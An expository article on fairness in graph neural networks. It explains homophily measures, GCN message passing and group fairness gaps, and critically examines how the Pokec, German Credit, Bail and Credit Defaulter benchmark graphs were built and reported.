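# Fairness in graph learning: the Pokec, German Credit and Bail datasets and bias that travels through connections

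## What changes when a prediction about one person depends on others?

Graph learning is machine learning that makes predictions from records and the connections between them. For example, a lender could use it to score a loan applicant partly on the records of people she knows. Fairness researchers study whether such predictions treat social groups differently, and how much of any difference comes from the connections.

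A conventional credit score is based on the applicant's own debts, payment history and length of borrowing, so it doesn't depend on who her friends are. Some firms have also used information about friends. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) cites Lenddo, which reportedly scored people on their social networking profiles, including who their friends were and what was known about those friends. The paper also models a lender who sees one noisy signal per person, and assumes that people tend to befriend others of similar creditworthiness. The lender's best estimate for an applicant is then a weighted average of her own signal and those of the people she is connected to, directly or through others.

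Suppose an applicant has one friend and the noise in each signal has a variance of one, in the paper's units. Her signal then gets a weight of 2/3 and her friend's gets 1/3. Ana and Bea both have a signal of 0, which is average, but Ana's friend has a signal of 1.5 and Bea's has −1.5. Ana scores 0.5 and Bea scores −0.5, although their own records are identical. With two friends who know nobody else in the data, the applicant's own signal gets a weight of only 1/2. The lender has a reason to use friends' signals, because in the model they carry information about the applicant and make the scores more accurate on average. But using them also lowers Bea's score for something she did not do.

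People can also be linked by ties other than friendship. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) lists shared employers, addresses, financial products and devices as channels through which defaults may be correlated. EU law limits some uses of such ties. The European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023) summarises a directive, applicable since 20 November 2026, under which social networks do not count as an external source for checking a consumer's creditworthiness.

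### People as nodes

A graph is a set of nodes, which here are usually people, and edges, which each link two nodes. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so Ana, who has one friend, has degree one. A sensitive attribute, written $s$, is a trait such as race, gender, age or region that predictions should not depend on.

Most work on fair prediction starts from a table with one row per person and treats the rows as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all the rows come from the same source and one person's row carries no information about another's. When people are connected, their rows are not independent. People link up because they are similar, live close by or share interests, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. Independence is a property of the data, whatever the model does. If a friend's default makes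 Ana more likely to default, their rows are dependent even if the lender never looks at friends.

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a trait. The obvious way to measure it is to take the share of edges that join two nodes of the same group. That number means little by itself, because a large group will mostly link to itself even when nobody cares about groups. Suppose a share $p$ of people belong to group A and the rest to group B, and draw the two ends of each edge at random. Both ends land in A with probability $p^2$ and both in B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the expected share of same-group edges is

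$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Two networks can both have 82% of their edges within groups but differ in whether people prefer to link to their own group. If the groups are equal in size, random linking would put 50% of edges within groups, so 82% indicates a strong preference. If the split is 90 to 10, random linking would give 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, so the same figure indicates no preference. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the split is 98 to 2 and 96% of random edges fall within a group.

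A common correction, adjusted homophily, subtracts the random share from the observed one and divides by the most that the difference could be:

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h - b}{1 - b},$$

where $h$ is the observed share and $b$ the random one. The two networks above score 0.64 and 0. One refinement matters when groups differ in how many ties they have. The standard formula computes $b$ from each group's share of edge ends instead of its share of people. If a fifth of the people hold two fifths of the edge ends, $b$ is 0.52, where a headcount would have given 0.68.

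The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Mironov and Prokhorenkova compared 1,000 pairs of molecular graphs, the raw share and adjusted homophily agreed on which graph was more homophilous in only 73% of pairs. Adjusted homophily also has a flaw, because removing an edge between two groups should raise it but can lower it. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) review sixteen measures for ordinary networks in *Homophily in Complex Networks* and also warn against using the raw share to compare networks whose groups differ in size.

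The raw share of same-group edges is still useful because it describes whom people are actually linked to, for whatever reason, and some outcomes depend on that. In experiments on recommending new links, *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) found that measures of each group's exposure in a ranked list responded mainly to this raw share and less to how far it exceeded the share expected by chance.

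The effect of connections also depends on which trait linked nodes share. Machine learning researchers usually measure homophily on the label, the outcome to be predicted, while fairness researchers measure it on the sensitive attribute, a distinction that *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) stresses. A network can have either kind of homophily without the other. Edges help predict repayment if borrowers who repay tend to know others who repay, and they give a model information about a person's race if people mostly know others of their own race.

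### What a graph neural network computes

Most of this research studies node classification or link prediction. In node classification, the model sees the whole graph and the labels of some nodes, and predicts the remaining labels, such as whether a person will repay a loan or which field they work in. In link prediction, it estimates how likely two nodes are to be connected, as a platform does when it suggests new contacts. Fairness in link prediction therefore concerns pairs of nodes. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) measure it as the difference between the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs. Most of the evidence on lending and bail concerns node classification.

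A graph neural network (GNN) describes each node by a list of numbers, its representation, which starts out as the node's own features. In each layer of the network, every node collects its neighbours' representations and combines them with its own. This step is message passing, also known as neighbourhood aggregation. The standard simple version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One GCN layer computes, for node $i$,

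$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is node $j$'s representation at layer $l$, $N(i)$ is the set containing node $i$ and its neighbours, and $d_i$ is the size of $N(i)$, which is $i$'s degree plus one. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, which are the same for every node. The function $\sigma$ is simple and non-linear, and often just replaces negative numbers with zero.

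In a small example, Ana has two friends who are connected only to her, and the only feature is the number of payments missed last year, which is zero for Ana and one and three for her friends. Ana's set has three members and each friend's has two, so her own value gets a weight of 1/3 and each friend's gets 1/√6, or about 0.41. Before the learned weights are applied, the sum is 0.41 × 4, or about 1.6. It would have been zero if her friends had never missed a payment. Each friend counts for more than Ana does, and the layer cannot change this because the same $W$ multiplies everyone's features. Kipf and Welling list this among the model's limiting assumptions and suggest an extra parameter to adjust the weight on a node's own features.

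A second layer repeats the operation on the first layer's results, so Ana's representation also includes information about her friends' friends. Two or three layers worked best on the document networks in the original paper.

Researchers measure what the edges contribute by comparing a GNN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses only a node's own features. Deleting the sum over neighbours from the formula leaves $\sigma(h_i^{(l)} W^{(l)})$, which is an MLP layer. Kipf and Welling ran this comparison on three collections of documents linked by citations, with only 20 labelled documents per topic. The MLP classified 46.5%, 55.1% and 71.4% of test documents correctly, and the GCN 70.3%, 81.5% and 79.0%. Ignoring edges can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, at least where labels are scarce and documents cite others on the same topic.

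### Two gaps between groups

Most papers in this field report two numbers. Write $y = 1$ for a positive true label (the person would repay) and $\hat{y} = 1$ for a positive prediction (the model approves the loan). Let $A_s$ be the share of group $s$ that gets a positive prediction, and $\text{TPR}_s$ the same share among only those members of the group with $y = 1$. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, use two measures, the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. In this notation they are

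$$\Delta_{SP} = |A_0 - A_1|, \qquad \Delta_{EO} = |\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1|.$$

In simple terms, ΔSP compares acceptance rates (*FairGSE*, 2025). ΔEO compares true positive rates, which here means acceptance rates among people who would repay. Papers usually report both in percentage points.

The table shows four ways of deciding on loans for ten invented applicants, five in group A and five in group B. Four of the applicants in A and two in B would repay.

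| Decision rule | Approved in A (of 5) | Approved in B (of 5) | Repayers approved in A (of 4) | Repayers approved in B (of 2) | ΔSP | ΔEO | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 25 | 7 |
| Perfect foresight | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal approvals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 8 |
| Approve everyone | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

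For the ordinary model, ΔSP is |4/5 − 1/5|, or 60 percentage points, and ΔEO is |3/4 − 1/2|, or 25 points. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would have a ΔEO of zero but a ΔSP of 40 points, because more people in A would repay. If the lender instead approved both groups at the same rate, ΔSP would fall to zero, but one person in A who would repay would be denied a loan, and ΔEO would return to 25 points.

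The two measures disagree because ΔSP counts everyone and ΔEO leaves out the people who would default. A group's acceptance rate is

$$A_s = \text{TPR}_s\,\pi_s + \text{FPR}_s\,(1-\pi_s),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the share of the group that would repay, TPR is the acceptance rate among repayers and FPR the rate among defaulters. When $\pi_s$ differs between groups, treating repayers alike and defaulters alike still gives unequal acceptance rates, unless the model accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate and so fails to tell them apart. Which gap to care about depends largely on whether one trusts the labels. If past discrimination is the reason fewer people in B repay, a ΔEO of zero takes that history as given.

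The last row is a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction. Both its gaps are zero, but it is useless for choosing borrowers, so a low ΔSP or ΔEO means little without the accuracy. In small groups, a single decision can also change the results sharply. Group B has only two repayers, so reversing the decision on one of them changes its acceptance rate among repayers by 50 percentage points.

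### What could methods for i.i.d. data miss?

Both gaps need only a list of decisions, labels and group memberships, so an auditor can compute them as easily for a GCN as for an MLP, without knowing anything about graphs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that studies centred on i.i.d. data cannot reflect the bias in connections. This objection must therefore be about where unfairness comes from, or about harm that falls along lines other than the usual groups. It combines three claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

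According to *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026), edges reveal group membership even after it is deleted from the features, because of repeated message passing in graphs where ties form mostly within groups. One direct test is to try to recover the deleted attribute, which Dai and Wang did on a sample of Pokec, a Slovak social network. They trained one model with friendships and one without to guess which region users came from. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is pure guessing. The model without friendships reached 0.69, so the profiles alone revealed a good deal about region, and the model with friendships reached 0.80.

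A gap that remains after the sensitive attribute is deleted is weaker evidence that bias travels through connections, because other columns could act as proxies for the deleted one even without edges. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) reports such a gap on German Credit, a table of borrowers whom researchers linked by similarity. Its stronger evidence is that some columns initially unrelated to the sensitive attribute became highly correlated with it after message passing.

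A different claim is that edges create gaps that the features alone would not. Leakage does not guarantee this, since a model may not use the group information available to it. The natural test is to compare an MLP with a GCN on the same people. On the same Pokec sample, Dai and Wang measured a ΔSP of 3.8 points for the MLP and 9.9 for the GCN, and papers as recent as *FairProp* treat it as established that message passing amplifies bias. But the GCN was also more accurate, at 70.2% against 65.3%, and where groups differ in their true labels, greater accuracy alone can raise ΔSP, as the perfect-foresight row of the table illustrates. Perfect accuracy would bring ΔEO to zero, yet ΔEO also rose, from 2.2 to 9.1 points, which makes accuracy alone an unlikely explanation in this case.

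The remaining claim is that people with few ties, or with segregated ones, get worse predictions. In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) surveyed 38 papers on the effect of having few ties and found explanations that were often poorly tested and sometimes contradictory. They then analysed the margin by which a model favours the right label over a wrong one. If this margin is positive on average, the chance of preferring the wrong label is at most $1/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the squared average margin divided by the margin's variance. Averaging over many neighbours cancels noise, which lowers the variance. In a simplified one-layer model, the lower bound on $R$ is proportional to $1/(1+1/d)$ for a node with $d$ neighbours. If the bound is 4 for a node with one neighbour, its chance of error is at most 20%. With ten neighbours and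 the same mix of labels, the limit falls to about 12%.

These are upper limits, and actual error rates could follow a different pattern. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also checked their theory on eight common benchmark networks. In CiteSeer, a network of documents, for instance, those with many links generally had lower test loss.

The claim about "segregated" people has less support. The average margin in the theorem depends on whether a node's neighbours share its label, not on their race or region, so segregation by group would hurt predictions this way only where it also changes the mix of labels around a person. ΔSP and ΔEO also may not reflect the harm to people with few ties. If such people are equally common in both groups, and the model misjudges them in the same way in each, both gaps can be zero even though the least connected applicants get the least reliable decisions.

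## Where do the Pokec, German Credit and Bail graphs come from?

Researchers test most methods for fair graph learning on the same six datasets. Three of them, Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA, record ties that people made themselves. The two Pokec graphs contain friendships on a Slovak social network, and NBA contains connections between basketball players on Twitter. German Credit, Bail and Credit Defaulter began as tables of borrowers and defendants, with no information about who knew whom. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) turned these tables into similarity graphs by linking people whose records were alike. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) call such datasets semi-synthetic because researchers made the edges between real people.

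The counts of people, edges and features in the table come from Qian and colleagues. "Ties per person" is twice the number of edges divided by the number of people, because each edge connects two people.

| Dataset | People | Edges | Ties per person | Features | Sensitive attribute | Label | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | 18.2 | 69 | Region | Working field | Friendship on Pokec |
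| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | 15.5 | 69 | Region | Working field | Friendship on Pokec |
| NBA | 403 | 10,621 | 52.7 | 39 | Nationality | Salary above the median | Connection on Twitter |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 21,742 | 43.5 | 27 | Gender | Good or bad credit risk | Similar records |
| Bail | 18,876 | 311,870 | 33.0 | 18 | Race | Crime after release | Similar records |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | 94.8 | 13 | Age | Default on a card payment | Similar records |

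### Friends on Pokec and players on Twitter

Takac and Zabovsky documented Pokec in 2012, and the anonymised data cover the whole network in that year. The data include millions of users, with profile entries such as gender, age, hobbies, education and field of work. Dai and Wang drew two samples from it by province, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, and left out users without ties. Each sample contains users from two major regions of a province, and the region is the sensitive attribute.

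The model has to predict which field a user works in. The fairness measures need a label with two values, so the fields have to form two classes, but Dai and Wang don't say which fields go where in their description of the data. A positive prediction on Pokec is a guess that someone works in one set of fields, so a gap means that the model's guesses differ by region. Nobody is denied anything as a result, whereas in lending a positive prediction is a loan, so a gap means that one group misses out more often.

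Many Pokec users also have no usable label. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, counted the people with each combination of label and sensitive attribute. In the paper's large version of Pokec-z, these combinations total 6,728 of 67,796 people, so about 90% lack one value or both. In Pokec-n they total 6,299 of 66,569. Dai and Wang trained on 500 labels and tested on half of the users who had both values. If labels are as scarce in their copy, the test set has a few thousand people, far fewer than the full graph. The remaining users still affect a GNN's results through message passing.

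The NBA graph is much smaller. Dai and Wang took a public table of about 400 players, with their age, nationality, salary and statistics for the 2016–17 season, and collected the players' connections on Twitter. The sensitive attribute is whether a player comes from the US or overseas, and the label is whether his salary is above the median. The larger group is 2.77 times the size of the smaller one, so the smaller group has about 107 players, with roughly 53 in a test set of half the data. If half of those earn above the median, ΔEO depends on about 27 players in that group, and changing the prediction for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by nearly four percentage points.

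The network is also very dense. The 403 players could form 81,003 pairs, and 13% of these pairs have an edge, so two layers of message passing can combine information from a large part of the league.

### Borrowers and defendants without known ties

German Credit comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online archive of datasets, where it is listed as *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). It has 1,000 records, each with 20 attributes and a label for good or bad credit risk. A Professor Hofmann supplied the data, and Strathclyde University made a second version, with some extra indicator columns, for algorithms that need numbers.

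In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, of Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, published a report correcting the data. The archive now also offers a corrected version. Its page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns that the older dataset "suffers from severe errors in the coding information" and adds background missing from the older page. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and 700 of them are good and 300 bad. The sample heavily overrepresents bad loans, so 30% isn't the bank's real default rate. All the records describe loans the bank made, so rejected applicants are missing. A model trained on them can learn which accepted applicants repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

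The most serious problem for fairness research is that the table combines sex with marital status in a single column. Code 2 in that column covers both single men and women who are not single, and the code table doesn't list female widows under any of the female categories. According to the archive's page, sex cannot be recovered from the column.

Two years after the correction, Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless list gender as the sensitive attribute, with the values male and female. If a researcher takes code 2 to mean "female", the women's group includes single men, and if "male", the men's group includes married women. A ΔSP on German Credit therefore compares two groups of borrowers, at least one of which includes both men and women. It may still be useful for comparing two algorithms, but it is poor evidence about how a model treats women.

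Bail, which some papers call Recidivism, contains 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Agarwal and colleagues cite Jordan and Freiburger's 2015 article on race, ethnicity and sentencing for the data. The records probably originated in the State Court Processing Statistics, a US Justice Department series on felony defendants in large urban counties, since the period and setting match.

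The Bail label concerns what the defendant did or would do after release. Agarwal and colleagues call its two values "bail" and "no bail", and a table in *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) calls it a bail decision, but it can't be what the judge decided because everyone in the data got bail. Agarwal and colleagues' main text defines the outcome as committing a violent crime, while their appendix refers to "a violent or nonviolent crime".

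ΔEO also depends on which class counts as positive. In Sasaki's counts, 7,104 defendants, or 38%, are in class 1. If class 1 means "committed a crime", ΔEO compares how often the model correctly flags reoffenders of each race. If it means "safe to release", ΔEO compares how often the model would release harmless defendants of each race. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other because they concern different people.

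As with German Credit, the people in the table had already been selected, in this case by judges deciding whom to release. If the judges held Black and white defendants to different standards, the released groups differ for that reason too.

Credit Defaulter comes from a 2009 study in which Yeh and Lien compared data-mining techniques for predicting which credit card clients in Taiwan would default. Agarwal and colleagues used a version that Ustun, Spangher and Liu had processed for a 2019 paper. It covers 30,000 people and has 13 features, including education, credit history and measures of spending and payment. The sensitive attribute is whether someone is older than 25. The smaller of the two age groups has 2,685 people by Sasaki's count, or 9% of the total. The two groups in Bail are almost the same size, at 9,317 and 9,559.

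### Making edges from a table

To build the three similarity graphs, Agarwal and colleagues start from the distance between each pair of people. They use the Minkowski distance, which adds up the differences between two rows of features:

$$d(u,v) = \Big(\sum_k |x_{uk} - x_{vk}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $x_{uk}$ is person $u$'s value on feature $k$. With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary straight-line distance. They then convert distance into similarity:

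$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{1 + d(u,v)}.$$

Identical rows have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards zero as the distance between rows grows. (The paper's formula has the minimum of the two rows where the distance should be, presumably by mistake.) Finally, they link two people if their similarity reaches a set percentage of the maximum, which is 80% for German Credit, 70% for Credit Defaulter and 60% for Bail. They don't explain these differences in the appendix that sets out the rule.

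It is also unclear whether "the maximum" means the highest similarity between any two people in the dataset or each person's highest similarity to anyone else. The difference matters even in a small example, where Carl, Dora and Eva borrowed 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 marks and the cutoff is 80%. The table gives distances first with only the loan amount, in thousands of marks, and then with gender as a second feature, coded 0 for Carl and 1 for the two women.

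| Pair | Distance (amount) | Similarity (amount) | Distance (amount and gender) | Similarity (amount and gender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl and Dora | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| Dora and Eva | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Carl and Eva | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.24 | 0.31 |

If only the amount is compared and the maximum applies to the whole table, the maximum is 0.67, the cutoff is 0.53, and only Carl and Dora get an edge. If each person has their own maximum, Eva's is 0.40, her similarity to Dora. Her cutoff is then 0.32, and Carl passes it at 0.33. Assuming a pair gets an edge when either person passes the other's cutoff, all three pairs now have edges. Under this reading everyone has at least one neighbour, including people whose records don't closely resemble anyone else's.

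The units matter as well. Suppose the closest person to Eva is at distance $d_{min}$, and write $\tau$ for the cutoff. Rearranging the rule shows that she accepts anyone within a distance of

$$\frac{1 + d_{min}}{\tau} - 1.$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, this limit is $1.25\,d_{min} + 0.25$. In thousands of marks, Eva's limit is 2.125, and Carl, at a distance of 2, is within it. In single marks, her limit is 1,875.25 and Carl is 2,000 away, so their edge disappears even though only the units have changed. This happens because the "1 +" in the similarity formula adds the same amount to every distance, whatever the units. Features with large values also dominate the sum unless someone rescales them first, and Agarwal and colleagues don't mention rescaling when they describe the rule.

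Including gender changes the example again. With a single maximum for the whole table, the cutoff falls to 0.38, so Dora and Eva gain an edge. With a maximum for each person, Carl and Eva lose their edge. Either way, the graph has relatively more edges between women. But if amounts were measured in single marks, gender would make almost no difference, because a gap of 1 is tiny next to gaps of 500 or more.

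By the paper's notation, the sensitive attribute entered the distance in the real graphs, because the row $x_u$ contains all of a person's attributes, including the sensitive one, and the similarity formula compares whole rows. For Bail, the paper also says that the edges reflect past criminal records and demographics. The evidence is weaker for the lending graphs, where the paper describes the edges as reflecting similar credit accounts (German Credit) or similar spending and payment patterns (Credit Defaulter). Agarwal and colleagues released the data and the finished edges with their code, so anyone could test this by recomputing the distances with and without the sensitive column. If the attribute was included, the rule for drawing edges produced some of each group's tendency to link to itself in these graphs.

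The edges in German Credit and Bail are computed from the table by linking similar rows, so they add no information about a person that isn't already there. Qian and colleagues similarly argue that repeating feature similarity as a graph gives a model no new insight. Linking similar borrowers also doesn't make one borrower's default depend on another's. In Pokec, by contrast, the friendships contain information that nobody could reconstruct from the profiles.

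The number of edges a person has also means something different in a similarity graph. In Pokec it reflects how many friends someone has on the site, while in Bail it reflects how many other defendants have a similar record. The number varies widely in Bail, where Agarwal and colleagues count an average of 34 edges per defendant with a standard deviation of 47. If a GNN does worse for people with few edges, it does worse for people with few friends on the site in Pokec, but for defendants with unusual records in Bail.

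A different rule would produce a different graph of the same people. For example, if researchers linked each client in German Credit to the ten most similar clients, the graph would have between 5,000 and 10,000 edges, depending on how many pairs were in each other's top ten. The current graph has more than twice as many.

### Different graphs under the same name

Published edge counts for these datasets vary a great deal, partly because papers count edges differently. Agarwal and colleagues report 22,242 edges for German Credit, 321,308 for Bail and 1,436,858 for Credit Defaulter. Qian and colleagues' figures are lower by 500, 9,438 and 15,000 respectively, exactly half the number of people in each dataset.

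Self-loops, which are edges from a person to herself, would explain this. GCN code commonly adds them so that the sum over a person's neighbours also includes her own features. If the code stores every ordinary edge in both directions, adds one self-loop per person and halves the total, the result is too high by half the number of people. For Bail, the total before halving is 2 × 311,870 + 18,876 = 642,616, the number of edges Sasaki reports. The three published figures for Bail therefore almost certainly describe the same graph.

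The same arithmetic turns Qian and colleagues' 617,958 edges for Pokec-z into Sasaki's 1,303,712, but it doesn't explain the 882,765 that Dai and Wang reported. They may have counted mutual ties twice and one-way ties once. The same could explain why NBA has 16,570 edges in Dai and Wang's paper but 10,621 in Qian and colleagues', since one player can follow another on Twitter without being followed back.

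Credit Defaulter, however, exists as at least two different graphs. Sasaki lists 304,754 edges, which after the same correction is 137,377. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of fairness research by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), also gives 137,377, less than a tenth of the 1.4 million edges in Agarwal and colleagues' graph. A person has about 9 neighbours on average in the smaller version and 95 in the larger one, so a GCN combines information from many more neighbours in the larger version. Results on "Credit" from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

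Pokec-z also comes in two sizes. Besides the large version, Sasaki uses one with 7,659 users, all of whom have both a label and a region. This smaller version can't be just the labelled part of his large one, which has only 6,728 such users. If he counted edges the same way for both, the small version has about 20,550 friendships, or 5.4 per user, compared with 18.2 in the large one. His small Pokec-n has 6,185 users.

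The share of users in class 1 also differs. It is 50% in Sasaki's small Pokec-z and 29% among the labelled users in the large version. Giving everyone the more common label would therefore be about 50% accurate on the small version and 71% accurate on the large one. An accuracy of 70% would be well above that baseline on the small version but slightly below it on the large one. The number of features per user varies too, with 59 in Dai and Wang's paper, 69 in Qian and colleagues' and 277 in Sasaki's.

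The sensitive attribute can also change. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* tried to reproduce an earlier study and found that the study's text, tables and code switched between gender and region for Pokec. The reproduction used gender, following the text. Dai and Wang chose region, and a gap between men and women on Pokec can't confirm or contradict a gap between regions.

### How later papers describe the edges

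Agarwal and colleagues state that they connected the people in the three tables themselves. Some later papers misreport this. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* correctly describes the edges in German Credit as similarity links, but describes those in Credit Defaulter as credit relationships. Both graphs were built with the same rule, and there is no record of any card holder lending to another or sharing an account.

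This mistake matters especially in link prediction. On Pokec the model predicts who is friends with whom, but on Credit Defaulter it predicts which pairs of people the distance rule connected. A fairness gap on Credit Defaulter therefore means that the model predicts the rule's output differently for pairs of different ages, which is weak evidence about access to credit or to other people.

Wang and colleagues list German Credit and Credit Defaulter as financial networks and Bail and Recidivism as criminological ones, and present all four as cases where biases in relationships "arise naturally". Their own tables suggest otherwise. The 30,000 card holders appear twice, once among the i.i.d. datasets as Default and once among the graphs as Credit, with the same source. Bail and Recidivism appear as separate datasets, but each has 18,876 people, and their edge counts differ by 9,438, exactly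 the number that self-loops would add. A researcher who used both to show that a method works on two criminal justice networks would be testing it twice on one table of defendants.

There are also errors about the groups. The caption of the main results table in Liu and colleagues lists the sensitive attributes as race and gender. According to another table in the paper, that is true only of Bail and German Credit, and the other four datasets use region, nationality or age.

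Other authors describe the data accurately. Sasaki calls Credit Defaulter and Bail "essentially tabular data" and groups them separately from Pokec, so readers can see whether a result holds on real friendships or only on edges that researchers added.

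## How does averaging over neighbours spread group membership?

Message passing mixes a person's features with those of her neighbours. If most of her neighbours belong to her own group, a feature that barely differs between groups can become a much stronger sign of membership. This is because averaging slightly reduces the difference between the groups but can reduce the differences between individuals within each group much more.

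### Cancelling individual variation

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a feature has mean $+\mu$ in A and $-\mu$ in B, with standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group. The standardised gap between the means, $2\mu/\sigma$, measures how well the feature separates the groups.

Now replace each person's value with the average over her $d$ neighbours, each of whom belongs to her own group with probability $h$. For someone in A, a neighbour's expected value is $h\mu - (1-h)\mu = (2h-1)\mu$, and for someone in B it is $-(2h-1)\mu$. The gap between the means therefore shrinks by a factor of $2h-1$. If the neighbours vary independently, the noise in their average is about $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, so the new standardised gap is

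$$\frac{2\mu}{\sigma}\,(2h-1)\sqrt{d}.$$

The groups become easier to tell apart when $(2h-1)\sqrt{d} > 1$. (The number of neighbours from each group also varies by chance, which adds a little noise, but this hardly matters when $\mu$ is small.)

The table uses $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 16$. The last column gives the AUC for guessing someone's group, assuming the values are normally distributed.

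| Value used for the guess | Standardised gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Own feature | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Neighbours' average, $h = 0.95$ | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Neighbours' average, $h = 0.6$ | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Neighbours' average, $h = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neighbours' average, $h = 0.05$ | 0.72, reversed | 0.69 |

Averaging amplifies the signal once $h$ exceeds 0.75 with four neighbours, 0.625 with 16, and 0.55 with 100. A network where people mostly link to the other group reveals membership just as well, because a model can learn to reverse the sign. Only a balanced neighbourhood hides membership, so *BeMap* (Lin et al., 2023) samples similar numbers of neighbours from each group.

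A GCN layer also includes the person's own features. If everyone has $d$ neighbours, it averages over $d+1$ people, and the standardised gap changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + d(2h-1)}{\sqrt{d+1}}.$$

In the example, the gap becomes 0.75 at $h = 0.95$ and stays at about 0.20 at $h = 0.6$.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, proved a more general version of this result. They set out to correct the common belief that any tendency to link within groups makes a GNN's representations more biased. Their theorem guarantees an increase in bias if

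$$(\nu_1 - \nu_2)^2 \min(\zeta_1, \zeta_2) > 1.$$

Here $\nu_1 - \nu_2$ is the factor by which the gap between the group means shrinks, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the expected numbers of people in the average for each group. For groups of equal size, the left-hand side is approximately the square of the GCN factor above.

The theorem assumes one round of linear averaging and normally distributed features with the same spread in both groups. It also assumes that each edge forms independently, with a probability that depends only on the two people's groups. "Bias" here means an upper bound on how much information the features carry about group membership, so the theorem doesn't directly predict a gap in loan approvals or other decisions.

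Jiang and colleagues also conclude that bias grows more in larger graphs if the chance of an edge between two people stays the same, because each person then has more neighbours. For a given share of within-group edges, bias also grows more when the groups are equal in size, because less of that share is then due to chance.

### Adding more layers

A second layer brings in neighbours' neighbours. Suppose everyone has 16 friends, $h$ is 0.95, and Ana's friends have no friends in common except her. Averaging twice then raises the standardised gap from 0.20 to about 1.9, and the AUC to 0.91. In real networks, a person's friends often have other friends in common, so the second layer usually reaches fewer new people and cancels less noise.

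*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* ignores the non-linear parts of the layers and treats several layers as repeated multiplication by the matrix of edges. One person's influence on another then depends on the number and strength of the paths between them. The paper therefore singles out within-group edges that touch well-connected people or form triangles. The effect of triangles is less clear from the calculation above, because they keep paths inside a group but also reduce the number of different people in the average.

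With many layers, almost all differences between people fade. Any set of values on a graph is a sum of patterns, and under repeated averaging, the patterns that change little across edges shrink slowest. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, point out that group membership can be one of these patterns. In the two-group example with $h = 0.95$, each round of averaging over neighbours keeps 90% of the difference between the group means, so 35% remains after ten rounds. With $h = 0.6$, each round keeps only 20%, and almost nothing is left after ten rounds. If no edges cross between the groups, the difference never fades.

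### Neighbours chosen for being alike

The calculation fails in a similarity graph. Suppose researchers link people with nearly equal values on the feature. If Ana's value is 0.5, her neighbours' values are also about 0.5, and so is their average. Averaging doesn't cancel individual variation here, because neighbours share it. The standardised gap stays close to 0.20 however many neighbours people have.

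The formula would give a very different answer, predicting a gap of 0.008 with 16 neighbours. With $\mu = 0.1$, a person's group is so weakly related to her value that only about 50.5% of these edges would fall within a group. The prediction is wrong because the formula assumes that Ana's neighbours from group B are typical of B, but the rule connects her to people who resemble her. The theorem in *FMP* doesn't apply either, since it requires edges to be unrelated to features once the groups are known.

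Real similarity graphs compare many columns at once, so neighbours can still differ in any one column, and averaging can change that column's values. But the edges add no information beyond what is in the table unless the rule for drawing them used the sensitive attribute and researchers then delete that column from the features. In that case, the edges bring the deleted information back.

The three similarity graphs differ in how much their edges could reveal about group membership. Qian and colleagues report the share of edges of each type, which is enough to calculate how many connect members of the same group.

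| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Edges within groups | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 80% | 57% |
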